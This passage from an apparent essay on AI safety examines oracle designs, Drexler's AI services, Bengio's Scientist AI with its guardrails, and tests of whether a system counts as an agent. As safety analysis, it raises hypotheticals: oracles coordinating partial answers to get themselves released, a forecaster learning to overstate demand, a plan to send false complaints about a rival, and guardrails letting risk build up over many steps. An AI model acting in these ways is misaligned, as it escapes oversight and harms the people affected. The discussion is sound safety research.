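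*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats an older criticism that isolating an oracle guarantees little if its aims conflict with those of its users. The counterfactual design partly answers this criticism by changing what the oracle can gain as well as isolating it. However, this answer depends on the automatic judge, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the oracle cannot manipulate.

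### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers that its designers consider safe. The list might contain the companies on a stock exchange. The oracle names the company whose shares it predicts will do best over the next week. Its reward is 1 if that company comes first, 0 if it comes last, and something in between otherwise.

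People read the answers, so an answer can still bring about what it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after the oracle has given it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

The reward must also be episodic, depending only on the current question. An oracle rewarded over many questions might give a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together. Separate oracles can create the same danger. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half of the answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before they start the other. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could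 supply half of a message that gets both of them released.

Asking the oracle repeatedly in the bakery test has a similar effect. A list of 32 actions allows about 1.1 quadrillion sequences over ten weeks, and nobody has checked them. Cutting prices for a week or taking out a loan may be harmless, but a bakery that does both repeatedly may go bankrupt. An oracle whose reward depends on one week's sales has no incentive to cause or prevent the bankruptcy. The designers' guarantee covers each answer separately but does not cover the plan that the answers add up to.

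Even the claim about incentives needs more than an episodic reward, as Krueger and colleagues found when they added population-based training.

### Drexler's AI services

The bakery could also replace its single adviser with separate programs for forecasting demand, setting prices, writing advertisements and suggesting what to change when sales fall short. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed that highly capable AI could take this form, as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task and together do what an agent would do. The system boundary encloses one service performing one task. The service must finish within limited time and resources, and must not carry an aim of its own into the next task.

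In the repeated-question test, the planning service recommends the next step, other services carry it out, and the sales figures go back to the planning service. The services together pursue the target of 1,000 loaves from week to week, although no single service needs to, because the software that connects them keeps returning the latest figures along with the target. This is part of the proposal's design, since the services are supposed to achieve together what an agent would. The proposal's safety claim is about the individual services, and people can inspect the work at the connections between them.

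A forum comment, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes Drexler as taking the importance of "agent-focused concerns" for granted. The comment argues that anyone who could build safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents, whether or not the safe AI had tools as components. If so, the possibility that someone will turn services into an agent is not an objection specific to services.

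The claim about the parts depends more on how developers train the services. If they train the demand forecaster only for accuracy, it may well have no aim beyond its task. But suppose they train the whole collection to increase weekly sales. If high forecasts lead the purchasing program to order more flour, and fuller shelves sell more bread, the forecaster will learn to overstate demand. The software still consists of separate services with the same kinds of inputs and outputs, but training now selects the forecaster's outputs for their effect on sales. A company might do this because, in line with Gwern's argument about competition, the collection trained as a whole may sell more bread.

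### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to have no goals. It has two parts. A world model generates possible explanations of the observed data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and estimates the probability of *Y* given *X*, averaged over the explanations.

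Each question has one correct probability according to the world model, so the system cannot choose among answers based on their effects. The exception is a question whose premise has a probability of zero, because any number then satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail, which checks questions and outputs, to reject such questions.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that an AI needs three things to be dangerous in the way agents are: intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, and it needs a lasting internal state to keep track of that preference. The paper proposes Scientist AI, which can act only by returning probabilities and which its developers try to keep from becoming goal-directed. It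 starts afresh with every question, so two identical questions get the same result.

In describing the repeated-question test, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn their Scientist AI into an agent, even inadvertently, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and using other software to carry out the answers. If the user includes new observations in each question, the system could also become aware of its own situation. The inference machine needs no memory for this, just as a language model needs none when other software stores the transcript.

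They also warn that requests for action plans can bring back dangerous subgoals without any reward function. Suppose the bakery's software requests the plan most likely to bring sales to 1,000 loaves, and the answer is to send the health inspector false complaints to get the rival bakery closed. The inference machine may have no preference about the rival and only be predicting correctly what would work. The target and the execution come from outside the machine, so its lack of a goal doesn't protect the rival.

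Bengio and colleagues' remedy is to use another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail, which estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. But limiting the risk of each action still lets risk accumulate over a run. If the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, and each week's action has a 0.5% chance, it approves every action. Over 200 weeks, the chance of at least one serious harm is then about 63% if the risks are independent. The guardrail can also consider an action's long-term effects, but when it checks the first action, most of the later actions haven't been proposed yet.

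*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the safety argument covers a component called the Predictor. It places any agency in a separate Scaffold, the software that sends questions to the Predictor and controls what is released. In *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the consequences, and the system compares these estimates with safety limits before it allows the action.

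Two requirements are meant to keep goals out of the Predictor. Most text enters its training data as a record that someone made a claim, so a person's expression of a goal is evidence about that person, not something for the Predictor to imitate. Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous when used behind its guardrail. They reason that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, very few possible Predictors make such errors, and nothing in the training selects for them.

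The proof doesn't cover misuse, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper specifies what the labelling of text must achieve but doesn't provide a complete algorithm for it. It also accepts the result of the repeated-question test, stating in its abstract that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

Self-fulfilling forecasts show how much this leaves to the Scaffold. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if the newspaper published them. The Predictor treats publication as part of the question, so each question has only one correct answer. The probability of a run is 0.1 if the newspaper publishes 0.1, and 0.9 if it publishes 0.9. But as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, the Scaffold must still choose which of several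 self-consistent answers to release. In this example, that choice largely determines whether the bank suffers a run. Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to consider predicted consequences, as long as its criteria are explicit and people can audit them.

The bakery's sales figures can also return to such a system in two ways. If the Scaffold includes last week's sales in the next question, the deployment becomes an agent, but the Predictor's training stays the same and the argument about the Predictor still applies. If the developers instead use sales figures to decide which version of the Predictor to keep, they select it for the consequences of its answers, much as the comparison of towns favoured the petrol forecast of 0. That breaks the consequence-invariance requirement, even if every version forgets each question and can only return probabilities.

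## Does the difference between tool and agent depend on where the boundary is drawn?

The bakery's program may have no goal, while the program and its owner together pursue sales of 1,000 loaves. Cases like this suggest a general argument that "tool" and "agent" are two descriptions of the same thing:

1. Every deterministic reactive system computes a stream function.
2. Any system that computes a function is transformational.
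3. Tools are transformational systems, and agents are reactive systems.
4. Therefore every deterministic agent is a tool under another description.

If the difference between tool and agent depended on where the boundary is drawn, asking developers to build tools instead of agents would be pointless, because they could comply by redescribing what they had already built.

The first premise is true if the input stream includes everything the system responds to. The second premise changes the meaning of "transformational". A transformational system has all its input before it returns its result, but the premise applies the word to anything an analyst can describe as a function. That includes the running-total program, which outputs its first total before the second number arrives and never finishes.

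Moving the system boundary, however, can change the class. The loop that fixed the shop's report is reactive, while the loop together with its files and tests is transformational. These are two systems, one of which contains the other, so this is not an example of one system that is both.

The third premise fails too. A lift controller is reactive, but it isn't an agent in any demanding sense, because it follows a rule that engineers wrote and would keep following it even if the rule stopped getting people to their floors. Miehling and colleagues exclude the thermostat from their definition of agency for a similar reason. They require a system to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat has fixed temperature thresholds and does not adapt.

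Conversely, a transformational system can pursue a goal. Suppose a planner receives a description of a flooded region, runs for a minute, returns one schedule for a month of relief deliveries, and stops. People then carry out the actions it selected. Suppose also that its developers tried many versions and kept the one whose schedules led to the most deliveries. If schedules that concealed shortages from donors brought in more supplies, the developers would tend to keep a planner that produced such schedules.

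| | No goal of its own | Pursues a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Transformational | A compiler | A planner selected for the effects of its plans |
| Reactive | A lift controller | An agent loop fixing a bug |

The planner also fits poorly into the usual distinction between tools and agents. It leaves action to its users, as a tool does, but selects actions to achieve a goal, as an agent does.

### Agency relative to four choices

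The argument fails, but whether a system is an agent could still depend on the boundary for other reasons. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that it depends on the boundary and three other choices. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Adapting earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues, they say that a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in light of that goal. They argue that someone must make a choice for each condition before judging whether a system meets it. The four choices together form a frame of reference.

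Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network to process what it observes, an analyst can count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Jiang that this choice can change which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best for the agent.

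The source of an action can also be unclear. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, so it seems wrong to say that the wall acted. A bird that flaps its wings does seem to be the source of the movement. To settle such cases in general, we could model what causes what, but we would first have to decide which variables to include. Abel and colleagues say that a system can count as an agent under one reasonable choice of variables but not under another.

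We can find a goal for any system that has outputs. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. A goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with all possible behaviour, since it makes no action better than any other. We need a further principle to exclude such goals, such as preferring simple goals or, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, attributing a goal only where doing so helps us understand the system.

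The last choice is what counts as adaptation. An analyst may call a fixed policy adaptive because it gives different outputs in different situations, or non-adaptive because it always does the same thing in the same situation.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They say their argument is philosophical and not yet a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Their examples support a weaker conclusion, that two reasonable frames can lead to different answers. One frame could still be better than another for a given purpose.

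The choices also differ in kind, because the choice of boundary determines which object we are discussing, the person or the person with the stick, while the choice about adaptation determines what we mean by "adaptive". Two analysts who disagree about whether a fixed policy is adaptive may agree about everything the policy will do. Many ordinary descriptions depend on definitions in this way. For example, people who agree on how far a village is from the nearest town may disagree about whether it is remote because they define the word differently.

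### The objection that this makes agency a matter of perspective

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". It could then no longer be an objective feature of anything. They don't want to infer agency from outward behaviour alone either, since very different mechanisms can behave alike. They propose to look at how a system processes information, and they distinguish three classes:

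- Class I systems have no memory. The output is proportional to the present input, apart from random noise, and the factor may change over time but not because of the input.
- Class II systems have an internal state, so past inputs affect the output, but the rule for combining past and present stays fixed.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

They argue that an agent has to be a Class III system, though not every Class III system is an agent.

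Kagan and colleagues simulated one device from each class, fed each a regular wave and plotted its output against its input. The points for a thermostat switch lay on two fixed lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it, traced the same loop in every cycle, which indicates memory with a fixed rule. When the memristor had an added mechanism that adjusted its sensitivity, the loop gradually shifted.

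These plots show real differences between the devices. Whether the classes avoid dependence on a frame is another matter. Leaving out noise, Kagan and colleagues define the simplest Class III system by two equations:

*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ(*I*ₜ)

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

Here *I*ₜ is the input at step *t*, *R*ₜ is the output, *T*ₜ is the current rule, and *G* updates the rule after each output.

A program that outputs the largest number it has received so far can be described as Class II or Class III. For the input 3, 1, 4, it outputs 3, 3, 4. In the Class II description, it stores one number and follows a fixed rule, "output the larger of the input and the stored number". In the Class III description, it starts with the rule "output the larger of the input and 0", and after it outputs 3, the rule becomes "output the larger of the input and 3". Its output has then changed its rule, as the equations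 for Class III require.

Kagan and colleagues describe the changing rule as a state variable. To classify a system, an analyst therefore has to decide what counts as state and what as rule, much the same choice Abel and colleagues describe under adaptation. Kagan and colleagues also list on/off thermostats under Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II. They acknowledge that the boundaries of nested systems are fuzzy.

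Their objection is still serious. If analysts could get any answer they wanted by choosing a frame, no safety rule could rely on the word "agent". To answer it, we need a test whose result the analyst can't choose once the frame is fixed.

### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers responded differently to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

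Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenters swap the probabilities so that the cheese is usually on the left, the chances swap too, and a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left once it has learned this over repeated trials. The mouse will also change its choice if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose.

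Two more experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice. Its position is therefore only a means. If its choice stopped affecting its position, it would also have no reason to respond to where the cheese was. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure that labels the variables in a causal model as decisions, goals or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, including that every agent always chooses what is best for its goal.

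The test also distinguishes an agent from Karnofsky's example of a tool, a program that displays the fastest route. The program responds to changes in the world, since it recommends another road when its map shows that the usual one is closed. But it would make the same recommendations even if drivers ignored them all, because programmers wrote it only to display the fastest route. So although its recommendations shorten journeys, the program does not choose them for that purpose.

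### The same test at two boundaries

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the device on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the replacement, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

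They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy is generally not an agent, since nothing updates it any more. The petrol forecast of 0 also fits this pattern.

| Change in the world | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
|---|---|---|
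| The heater now cools the room | The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold | The designers would have built another thermostat |
| A trained program's actions have different effects | The frozen policy stays the same | Training would have produced another policy |
| Shortages have probability 0.3 + 0.5*p* instead of 0.2 + 0.5*p* | The program still publishes 0 | The comparison of towns would have kept a forecast of 1 |

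The answers in the two right-hand columns are consistent because they concern different systems. Kenton and colleagues say that the relevant system for detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the process that created the agent, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

Language models are harder to classify. A coding agent's model has the same weights on every call, so it looks like a fixed policy. But suppose the developer writes at the start of a session that the command for running the tests now deletes the customer database. A competent agent will stop using that command. The model is following the same fixed policy if we treat the message as another input, but the agent has adapted if we treat the message as a change to the world that it learns about before settling on a policy for the session. Miehling and colleagues take the second view,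 counting a language model's use of its context as a less sophisticated form of adaptation than changing the model itself.

How developers built a system can affect whether it counts as an agent, even when its diagram stays the same. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make recommenders safer by rewarding them for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. An earlier analysis had concluded that such a recommender would have no incentive to change its users' opinions. But developers commonly fit the user model to records of past clicks. If people responded differently to recommendations, those records would be different, and so would the user model and the recommender's policy. A recommender built this way adapts to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign that its influence is goal-directed.

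### What the analyst still has to supply

The procedure starts from a list of variables, and Kenton and colleagues say that the labels have meaning only relative to that list. If the real goal is missing from the list, the procedure labels whatever leads directly to that goal as the goal. If the list includes the mouse's position but not its choice, the procedure labels the position as the decision. In the route example, suppose we add the program's predicted journey time for each route to the list. The program picks the route with the shortest predicted time, so it can pass the test with predicted time as its goal. It then has a goal within its own calculation, but it still doesn't try to shorten anyone's actual journey.

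The analyst must also specify which variables belong to a single trial and which describe the rules that hold across trials, such as how slippery the ice is. The difficulty with the developer's message comes from this choice. The procedure can also miss a boundary between agents. When a human and a robot share one goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider an error that future work should correct. This applies to the bakery if the program shares the owner's target.

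In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that variables have to be sorted by hand and that the answer is only yes or no. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is and has two possible moves. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A system always scores 0 for a goal that it can't affect.

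This measure also depends heavily on the choice of variables. If we allow goals that concern only a system's own outputs, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because we can always say that it wanted to produce what it produced. MacDermott and colleagues therefore expect to learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. If we leave out the variable that a system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. They recommend reading the score as the evidence of goals that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that the system lacks goals.

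### Relative but not arbitrary

The results of every test so far depend on the analyst's choices, but they aren't arbitrary. Many quantities in physics are like this. *Wigner's Frame* (2025), a paper on quantum mechanics, notes that position and energy have meaning only relative to a frame, and it allows for definite facts about what each observer has measured relative to their own frame. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and about 105 km/h relative to the track. Once the analyst has chosen a frame, the passenger's speed in it is fixed.

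*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar view of agents. Its definitions depend on explicit choices, such as what counts as outside the system and over what period the system's actions should make a difference. But it says that this dependence is "not an arbitrary observer effect", and it compares systems only under matching choices. By that standard, comparing one company's model over a single call with another company's agent over a month does not show that the first product is less of an agent.

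The analogy with speed is limited because physics has an exact rule for converting a speed from the train's frame to the track's, but nobody has a general rule for working out from facts about the parts whether a larger system is an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) provides part of such a rule. A group can be treated as a single agent if a simpler model that treats it that way correctly predicts the effects of intervening on the parts.

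One of their examples is a common design in reinforcement learning. A component called the critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and a component called the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor at high ones, so neither aims at the reward itself. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could also describe the pair as a single agent that seeks reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a task with a single step, this description correctly predicts the effects of interventions. The pair therefore aims at the reward even though neither component does.

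Treating a group of agents as a single agent sometimes fails. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay at its original level.

| How each country decides | Error when countries are treated as agents | Error of the baseline |
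|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents removed about 95% of the error under the first voting system and 89% under the second. When a random citizen decided, this approach did worse than the baseline. A different description of those countries as agents might still work, because the researchers assumed one form of goal and relied on a neural network to learn how citizens' preferences translate into it. But the researchers drew the boundary around the country in all three cases, and how well this worked depended on how the countries made decisions.

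Jørgensen and colleagues agree that any variable counts as an agent if all outcomes are equally good under its goal, but they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, drawing a boundary around a group of parts whose rules never respond to anything can't produce a non-trivial agent.

It would be better still if a system's own workings determined its boundary. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for entities in simulated worlds by searching for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. His intuition is that partial living organisms are much rarer than whole ones, so finding part of one makes it more likely that the rest is there. A soap bubble also meets this condition, so an entity needn't be an agent. Biehl leaves the definition of goals to later work. He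 calculates the entities only for very small systems, because large ones would require considerable approximation.

Until such a method works for real software, people have to choose the boundary according to what they want to know. An owner who wants to know whether a thermostat will cope with a new heater needs to consider the thermostat alone, which will not adapt. A developer who wants to know whether a forecaster will learn to influence its readers has to include the process that selects which forecasters to keep.
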